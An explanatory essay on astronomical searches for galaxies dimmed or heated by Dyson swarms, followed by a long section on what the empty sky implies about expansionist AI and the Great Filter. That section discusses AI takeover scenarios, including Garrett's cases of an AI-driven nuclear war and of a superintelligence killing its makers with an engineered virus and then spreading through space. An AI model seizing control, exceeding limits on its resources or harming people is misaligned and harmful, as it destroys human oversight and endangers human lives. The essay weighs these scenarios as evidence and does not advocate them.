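*Placing a limit on star-fed Kardashev type III civilisations* (Annis 1999) describes a way to find galaxies that a civilization has finished settling. More massive spiral galaxies rotate faster and normally have more stars, which make them brighter. Astronomers call this link between rotation speed and brightness the Tully-Fisher relation. Enclosing a galaxy's stars would dim it without changing its mass, so it would be fainter than other galaxies that rotate at the same speed. Elliptical galaxies follow a similar rule that involves their size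 and the random speeds of their stars.

Astronomers measure dimming in magnitudes. A galaxy that lies $\Delta m$ magnitudes below the trend has lost a fraction

$$\alpha = 1 - 10^{-0.4\,\Delta m}$$

of its light. Annis set the threshold at 1.5 magnitudes, or 75%, because ordinary galaxies scatter too widely for a smaller deficit to mean much. He found no such galaxy in a sample of 137. (Later papers count 163 galaxies in his study, 57 spirals and 106 ellipticals.)

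Carrigan's conclusion that fewer than 1% of galaxies are dark in this way is too strong. Zackrisson and colleagues noticed that many galaxies would have been too faint to be included in the sample if they had been dimmed by 75%. By one estimate, only about 17 of Annis's 57 spirals would still have been bright enough. Finding no dark galaxies among 17 means that up to 16% of spirals could be dark, at 95% confidence.

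The same team repeated the test with a larger catalogue of 4,861 galaxies. It had to discard most of them, because many of the listed distances had been calculated by assuming that each galaxy followed the trend, which would hide any exception. It kept 1,359 galaxies in groups whose average distance could be used instead. Eleven of these were at least 75% dimmer than the trend predicted. Four of the eleven belong to two small groups whose distances are probably wrong, and none of the eleven had the shape or infrared brightness of a convincing candidate.

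About 400 galaxies in the sample would have remained detectable after losing 75% of their light. The team therefore estimated that at most 3% of spirals could host such a civilization, a cautious limit that allows all eleven candidates to be artificial. If none is, the tentative limit is 0.3%. That figure means fewer than one in 400, and at 95% confidence it would be about 0.7%. The method works less well for civilizations that capture more of their galaxy's light. Only 9% of the galaxies would have remained detectable after losing 90% of their light, and none after losing 99%.

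### Galaxies that are too bright in the infrared

Griffith and colleagues looked for waste heat instead of missing starlight. They used the infrared satellite WISE, which can resolve about 100,000 galaxies and later supplied data to Project Hephaistos. For the reddest sources, they calculated how much of the infrared light could be waste heat if the galaxy were otherwise an ordinary elliptical. This calculation counts the glow of natural dust as waste heat, so it gives an upper limit.

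The search found no galaxy with waste heat above 85% of its starlight. Fifty galaxies, including Arp 220, were above 50%, and these are presumably dusty galaxies that are forming stars very quickly. A civilization that used half of its galaxy's starlight could still be among them, and one that used less would be easy to confuse with dust. The search also excluded many elliptical galaxies, because an early step removed every object with the infrared colours of a star, even though waste heat equal to a few percent of the starlight would have been noticeable in a dust-free elliptical.

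Infrared light can reveal civilizations that a brightness test would miss. A civilization that drew its power from something other than starlight would leave its galaxy as bright as before, but the WISE search would have detected waste heat greater than 5.7 times the starlight. Griffith and colleagues also checked 1,732 sources that radio surveys had found by their hydrogen gas. A completely enclosed galaxy with swarms warmer than about 150 kelvin would be bright in the mid-infrared and show little or no visible light, and none of the sources matched that description.

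The radio astronomer Michael Garrett then tested 93 of the WISE sources by comparing their infrared and radio emission. The two normally rise together because young massive stars heat dust, which glows in the infrared, and later explode, producing radio waves. Waste heat would add only infrared. As Centauri Dreams reported in 2015, the sources followed the normal relation, and Garrett concluded that advanced Type III civilizations "basically don't exist in the local Universe". That conclusion goes beyond what 93 galaxies can show. His abstract, reposted in The Dragon's Gaze's *Application of the mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015), lists nine outliers, of which at least three have good natural explanations and the others had received little study. The test has no fixed threshold in starlight, but it can detect only a large infrared excess. If waste heat supplied half of a galaxy's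 infrared light, the ratio of infrared to radio would only double, which natural variation could hide.

### The searches of 2026

Two searches published in 2026 report much smaller percentages. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, treated all the light that WISE recorded from 19,617 nearby galaxies at 12 or 22 micrometres as possible waste heat. The typical upper limit was 1.7% to 2.9% of the light of a galaxy like the Milky Way, depending on the temperature of the waste heat. Because these percentages are relative to a galaxy like the Milky Way, a limit of 1.8% becomes 18% of the starlight of a galaxy a tenth as bright.

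Their main result is that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies turn more than about 21% of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at 300 kelvin, but this does not follow from their method. They counted the galaxies whose upper limit fell below that threshold, about 18,600 of them, and calculated how rare such civilizations must be if none of these galaxies has one. But a galaxy with more waste heat than the threshold would have an upper limit above it, so it could not have been counted. Any such civilization would be in the other thousand or so galaxies, 5% of the sample, which the method cannot rule out. The team had also removed galaxies with the colours of a starburst or an active black hole, which a Type III galaxy might share.

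Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, studied only 129 galaxies but modelled each one in detail. They used its brightness in up to 24 bands, from ultraviolet to mid-infrared, to estimate the contributions of stars, dust and any active black hole. They then added swarms that capture a fraction $\alpha$ of the starlight and give the same energy back as heat:

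$$L_\nu' = (1-\alpha)\,L_\nu + \alpha\,L\,b_\nu(T)$$

Here $L_\nu$ is the starlight at frequency $\nu$, $L$ is its total over all frequencies, and $b_\nu(T)$ is the spectrum of a blackbody at temperature $T$, scaled so that its total is one. A swarm must dim the stars by as much energy as it adds in the infrared. Astronomers cannot check this balance from infrared colour alone.

To measure their sensitivity, they made eleven copies of each galaxy's data with between 0% and 50% of the starlight converted to heat at 300 kelvin. They counted a detection only if adding swarms to the model improved the fit by clearly more than expected from two extra parameters alone. Half of the ellipticals passed this test when 4% to 5% of their starlight was converted, but half of the spirals passed only at about 20%, because spirals have more dust. None of the 129 real galaxies passed, and the model without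 swarms was preferred for every one of them.

The researchers used the number of artificial signals they recovered to calculate, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies like these could have swarms capturing 25% of the starlight. The limit is weaker for swarms capturing 5%, at 14.6% of galaxies. They also limited how much starlight swarms could be capturing in individual galaxies, with a median limit of 0.3% for 29 quiet ellipticals and similar galaxies. This is lower than the detection threshold because ruling out a large amount of waste heat takes less evidence than establishing that some exists.

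For galaxies with a dust-shrouded black hole, which remain difficult, the limits can be as weak as 50% to 70%. In the spiral galaxy M77, swarms accounted for 18% of the starlight in the model that included them. When the team left out the galaxy's centre, the figure fell to 10%, which is statistically consistent with zero. Waste heat from a settled galaxy should be spread out like its stars, so the drop suggests that the black hole produced the apparent signal.

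| Search | Galaxies | Captured starlight needed to stand out | What it could miss |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Annis | 137 | 75% | Galaxies too dim to enter the sample |
| Zackrisson and colleagues | 1,359 | 75% | Most galaxies dimmed by 90% or more |
| Griffith and colleagues | about 100,000 | 85% | Civilizations that resemble dusty galaxies |
| Garrett | 93 | No fixed share | Moderate infrared excesses |
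| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 | About 21% of a Milky Way's light | Galaxies with strong infrared light of any origin |
| Curtis and colleagues | 129 | 4–5% in ellipticals, 20% in spirals | Swarms colder than 100 kelvin |

Even at the best of these thresholds, engineering on an enormous scale could go undetected. In a spiral as bright as the Milky Way, 20% of the starlight equals the output of six billion Suns. Curtis and colleagues hope to extend their method to some ten million galaxies, but most of those have data in fewer bands. With only the 14 bands available from wide surveys, the method detected nothing below 15%, even in ellipticals.

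### Dim stars and cold swarms

All these thresholds are shares of a galaxy's light, not of its stars. Most of the light comes from a small number of bright stars. Dim stars are far more numerous and last much longer, and Curtis and colleagues cite the astronomer Brian Lacki's argument that settlers who want a lasting supply of energy would naturally choose them for these reasons. Zackrisson and colleagues estimate that stars in their stable, hydrogen-burning phase supply only 40% to 50% of the starlight at the wavelength they used. Settlers could enclose all of these stars, the great majority in a galaxy, without dimming it enough to reach the 75% threshold.

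Cold swarms are another gap, because a sufficiently cold swarm emits almost nothing at the wavelengths that WISE observed. At around 50 kelvin, its heat would resemble that of ordinary interstellar dust. Lacki searched Planck satellite data for the most extreme case, whole galaxies enclosed by material just above the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, and found none in a survey that covered about three million galaxies. The search did not rule out partly enclosed galaxies with swarms at a few tens of kelvin. Such swarms would need a great deal of material. By the formula for a complete shell, one at 50 kelvin around the Sun would be 62 times as far out as the Earth and have about 3,900 times the area of a shell at the Earth's distance. PRIMA, a proposed far-infrared space telescope, could help distinguish cool swarms from dust.

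## What the absence of artifacts says about expansionist AI

Carrigan wrote almost nothing about artificial intelligence beyond his one remark about robots and computers, but artifact searches also cover structures built by machines. A structure that absorbs a star's light must give off the same amount of heat whether its builders are animals or computers, and even if they are long dead. Later writers have therefore used the search results to argue about expansionist AI, meaning an AI system that spreads through space and uses the matter and energy it reaches, whether or not its makers survive.

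### Artifacts built by machines

Bradbury, Cirkovic and Dvorsky (2011), in *Dysonian Approach to SETI*, proposed searching for large engineering projects alongside radio signals. According to Centauri Dreams' *Rethinking SETI’s Targets* (2012), they also wanted researchers to study how artificial and superintelligent minds might develop, since this affects what to look for.

Temperature is the clearest example. Astronomers had usually pictured a Dyson sphere warm enough for living things, but computers work more efficiently in the cold. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

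$$E = kT\ln 2$$

of heat, where $k$ is the Boltzmann constant and $T$ is the temperature. A computer at 50 kelvin could therefore erase six times as many bits with the same energy as one at 300 kelvin. Gilster, in *Eternal Monuments Among the Stars*, quotes the three researchers' suggestion that a machine civilization's shell might be closer to 50 kelvin than to 300, which would put it outside the range Carrigan searched.

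The drawback is that cold shells need a lot of material. At one kilogram per square metre, a shell around the Sun at 50 kelvin would have more than half the mass of Jupiter, and one at 10 kelvin would have a third of the mass of the Sun.

Robert Bradbury had earlier designed a "Matrioshka brain", a set of computing shells nested around a star like Russian dolls. In a mailing-list post, *Reversible computing & MBrains*, he explained that each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it, and that the outermost would radiate at close to the temperature of the cosmic background. Nesting the shells lowers the temperature of the escaping heat but leaves the amount almost unchanged. Ćirković and Bradbury (2005), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, accepted that starlight would keep such machines warmer than the background, and suggested looking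 for them in the outer parts of the galaxy, where there is less starlight.

Bradbury and his co-authors also expected Dyson spheres to outlive their builders. A swarm lasts only while it is maintained, so the long-lived ruins Carrigan hoped to find might have to be run by something like an AI.

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, tried to estimate whether we are more likely to detect artificial or biological intelligence. He drew the factors of the Drake equation at random from wide ranges, 100,000 times per simulation. He assumed that artificial intelligences had to meet an extra condition but typically lasted a million years, against a thousand for biological ones. In his main scenario, the Milky Way's detectable intelligence was artificial in 48% of runs and biological in 16%, and there was none in the rest. Much of that lead comes from counting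 a run as artificial if it had at least one artificial intelligence, however many biological ones it also contained. The median numbers of the two kinds were similar, at 0.68 and 0.46.

### The argument from the empty sky

The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever step or steps stop most lifeless matter from becoming a visible, expanding civilization. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, notes that we can see more than $10^{20}$ stars and that none has produced such a civilization. The odds against any one star producing one must therefore be at least about $10^{20}$ to one. If a tenth of the filter, or two of those twenty powers of ten, still lies ahead of us, our own chance of spreading to the stars is below 1%.

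People who worry about AI sometimes suggest that it is the part of the filter that lies ahead. There is a simple argument against this:

1. An AI that destroyed its makers would usually go on to expand through space.
2. Its expansion would be visible from far away.
3. We see nothing of the kind.
4. Therefore, AI takeover is not how most civilizations end.

Katja Grace appears to have been the first to make this argument, in 2010. Her post *SIA says AI is no big threat* points out that an AI that rearranged the reachable universe would itself have passed the whole Great Filter. Hanson made the same point in a parenthesis, and a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), developed it. Another LessWrong post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, took the absence of such AIs as a reason to think unfriendly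 AI could not be the most dangerous risk we face.

That last conclusion does not follow. If hardly any civilizations got this far, we can learn little about our own danger from the fate of most of them. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* allows for this. A planet might have one chance in $10^{100}$ of producing intelligent life, while intelligent life has only one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of powerful AI. The sky would then be empty, and we would still be in grave danger from AI.

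### How much the empty sky can tell us

Suppose that, on average, $\mu$ civilizations have reached our stage early enough and near enough for us to see what became of them. If each independently becomes a visible expander with probability $q$, the chance of seeing none is

$$P = e^{-\mu q}$$

The empty sky favours a low value of $q$, but how strongly depends on $\mu$:

| Expected civilizations ($\mu$) | Chance of an empty sky if $q=0.5$ | Chance if $q=0.01$ | Odds in favour of $q=0.01$ |
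|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 99.99% | 1.005 to 1 |
| 1 | 61% | 99% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.67% | 90% | 134 to 1 |

Nobody knows $\mu$. Someone who thought 10 and 0.01 equally likely would have to average over both, and the odds in favor of a low $q$ would then be only 1.9 to 1. If civilizations like ours are rare, we would expect an empty sky whatever $q$ is, so an empty sky is weak evidence for a low $q$. It is much more informative about $\mu$, since someone convinced that $q$ is 0.5 who started at even odds would become more than 99% confident that civilizations like ours are rare.

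A commenter on the low-priority post reached a similar result, starting with a 70% probability that intelligence is rare, 20% that it is common and visible, 5% that it is common but hidden, and 5% that it usually destroys itself. Ruling out the visible case raises the probability that intelligence is rare to 87.5%, but raises the probability that it usually destroys itself to only 6.25%.

There is a further difficulty, because $q$ includes every route to expansion. Let $a$ be the probability that AI takes over, $x$ the probability that such an AI expands visibly, and $y$ the probability that a civilization which avoids a takeover does so. Then

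$$q = ax + (1-a)y$$

If $x$ and $y$ are equal, $a$ drops out and the empty sky is not evidence for or against AI takeovers. It is evidence against takeovers only to the extent that an AI that seized control is more likely to expand than a civilization that kept control. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a more recent forum post, is optimistic because we see no AI disasters. One reply objects that we see no civilizations that survived AI either.

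Grace's title refers to a much stronger argument, based on the self-indication assumption (SIA). This rule for reasoning from one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers are in our situation. In the example with two values of $\mu$, SIA gives the crowded universe a thousand times the weight of the nearly empty one, which raises the odds in favour of the low $q$ from 1.9:1 to about 117:1. Under SIA, the empty sky is therefore substantial evidence that we will not produce an expansionist AI, though it also suggests that something else will stop us.

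Many philosophers reject SIA. Grace notes that under its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, we should expect no AI explosion if AIs belong to the group of observers we compare ourselves with, and should expect one otherwise. The commenter who arrived at 87.5% added that SIA would make us confident that we live in a simulation, in which case our sky would be a poor guide to the universe outside it.

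### Whether anyone else got this far

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that we may well be alone. They say that multiplying single best guesses in the Drake equation hides how uncertain those guesses are. Suppose the galaxy has a billion suitable planets, and there is a 50% chance that life is almost certain to arise on each of them and a 50% chance that the odds on each are only one in $10^{20}$. The average number of planets with life is then half a billion, yet there is about a 50% chance that there are none. According to De Visscher, we were alone in the Milky Way about 30% of the time in their simulation based on published estimates, and a second simulation with a wider range of values also gave a chance above 30%.

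De Visscher excluded the most pessimistic values for the origin of life because they would require a universe far larger than the one we can observe, which makes them untestable. That exclusion is a matter of convenience, since life may be that rare even if no one can test it. When he allowed life to be far less likely to arise, the chance of an empty galaxy rose from 36% to about 95%, and the chance of an empty observable universe rose from 0.13% to about 70%. Under those assumptions, the rarity of life is enough to explain the absence of expansionist AIs.

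### Would an AI expand?

Michael Garrett, who tested the WISE galaxies with radio data, argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI may destroy civilizations before they can settle a second planet, because it advances much faster than space travel. He estimates that such civilizations are detectable for only 100 to 200 years. Even if a new one arose every century, a rate he considers optimistic, the galaxy would contain only one or two at a time, and radio searches would probably miss them.

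Garrett's explanation accounts for silence better than for missing artifacts. At his rate, 50 million civilizations would have arisen in the past five billion years. The chance that none of them produced an expanding AI reaches 5% only if the probability for each was about six in 100 million or lower. In one of his scenarios, an AI-driven nuclear war could destroy the machines along with their makers. In another, a superintelligence that no longer needs its makers kills them with an engineered virus, and the superintelligence would survive. Garrett also writes that a post-biological civilization would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. His explanation therefore works for missing artifacts only if practically every AI that outlives its makers also dies or does not spread.

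In the discussion *Note that AI is certainly not a great filter*, one participant thinks an AI could be able to cause human extinction but still far from able to colonize the universe. Another replies that more energy would help with almost any goal, so most very capable AIs would try to capture the output of the stars. Ćirković and Bradbury thought that the urge to expand might be left over from biological evolution and absent in machines. However, an AI without that urge could still expand to gather energy for some other goal.

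The low-priority post suggests that designers would normally limit how much time, space and energy an AI may use. It argues that anyone skilled enough to build a machine capable of taking over the universe is unlikely to be careless enough to leave those limits out. This may be true of most designers, but if there are many civilizations, a single failure would be enough to produce an expansionist AI.

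*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* considers it unlikely that an AI would take over the Earth and then stop growing before it became visible across space. Humanity uses far less power than the Sun puts out, so an AI could stop at many levels in between. But even slow compound growth would close that gap within a few thousand years, so the AI would need a lasting reason not to grow. Someone replying to the post doubts that we can guess a superintelligence's motives at all, and compares us to squirrels who expect it to hoard nuts.

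### Would we notice?

An AI could also expand without enclosing any stars. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) describes Sergey Popov's 2026 proposal that civilizations will leave more and more decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see little point in settling a galaxy for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that a rational AI would still send out probes to gather knowledge and to keep copies, in several places, of whatever it values.

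By his figures, this would take little energy. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed carries $4.5\times10^{13}$ joules, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to one square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. It could cross the galaxy in ten million years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. Even if a billion outposts each used as much power as all of humanity, together they would use only one twenty-thousandth of the Sun's output, which is too little for any infrared survey of galaxies to detect.

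If AIs usually expand like this, takeovers could be common and the sky would look just as it does. Ivliev, however, thinks that even one old civilization of this kind should have left probes in or near the solar system, and he takes their absence as evidence that no such civilization arose within reach of us. But hardly anyone has looked for small, inactive probes here, and his own theory predicts that they would be inconspicuous, so we don't yet know that they are absent.

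Under the aestivation hypothesis of Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Ćirković, civilizations wait instead. Aestivation means sleeping through a hot season. Since the energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible might save its resources until the universe is colder. The cosmic background is now at 2.7 kelvin and should level off near $10^{-30}$ kelvin in the very distant future. The same amount of energy could then erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits.

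Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that this calculation assumes a computer can get rid of its entropy, or disorder, only by heating the cosmic background. Today's universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium and can absorb that disorder instead. Erasing one bit uses up one unit of order in such matter at any temperature, so waiting for the universe to cool gains nothing. It is also unclear why a civilization so careful with its resources would let the stars burn. One answer is that a star turns less than 1% of its mass into light over its life, which might be a small loss to a civilization able to use the rest. Even so, a sleeping civilization would need to stop less patient rivals from taking its supplies, and its defenses might be visible.

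Existing galaxy surveys also have gaps, and could miss an AI that used a fifth of a spiral galaxy's starlight. In our own galaxy, most of the evidence against an old expansionist AI that consumes whatever it reaches is that the Earth is still intact.

### Expansion near the speed of light

That fact is hard to interpret, because nobody could be here to observe the opposite. The problem is most serious for AIs that expand very fast, a case that Hanson and the physicist Jay Olson have both modelled. Light from the start of an expansion a billion light-years away takes a billion years to reach us. A front moving at half the speed of light arrives a billion years after that light, leaving plenty of time to detect it. At 99% of light speed, the front arrives only about ten million years after the light.

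The effect on what we should expect to see can be calculated for a static universe. Suppose an expander started a time $t$ ago. We could see it by now if it began within a distance $ct$, and it would already have reached us if it began within $vt$, where $v$ is its speed. Of all the starting places within $ct$, the share from which we would see it without yet having met it is

$$1-\left(\frac{v}{c}\right)^3$$

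This is 87.5% at half of light speed and about 3% at 99% of light speed. For settlers traveling at Carrigan's figure of a thousandth of light speed, it is practically 100%.

If we take our own existence as given, only the places in that share count as evidence. For expanders at 99% of light speed, the odds of 134 to 1 for $\mu=10$ then fall below 1.2 to 1. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* argued on these grounds that life could be common and almost every young civilization would still see an empty sky. Others doubted that a probe could survive collisions with interstellar dust at such speeds, or slow down at its destination.

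The more serious reply in that discussion was that fast expanders would leave few places for new civilizations to arise. If they had been common for billions of years, almost all civilizations with empty skies would have lived much earlier than we do. Our late arrival on an untouched planet is then evidence against fast expanders having been common, and counting it restores the full 134 to 1. Hanson and his colleagues argue instead that humanity seems early compared with the trillions of years that many stars will shine. They suggest this is because expanding civilizations will soon occupy most of the universe and leave no room for latecomers.
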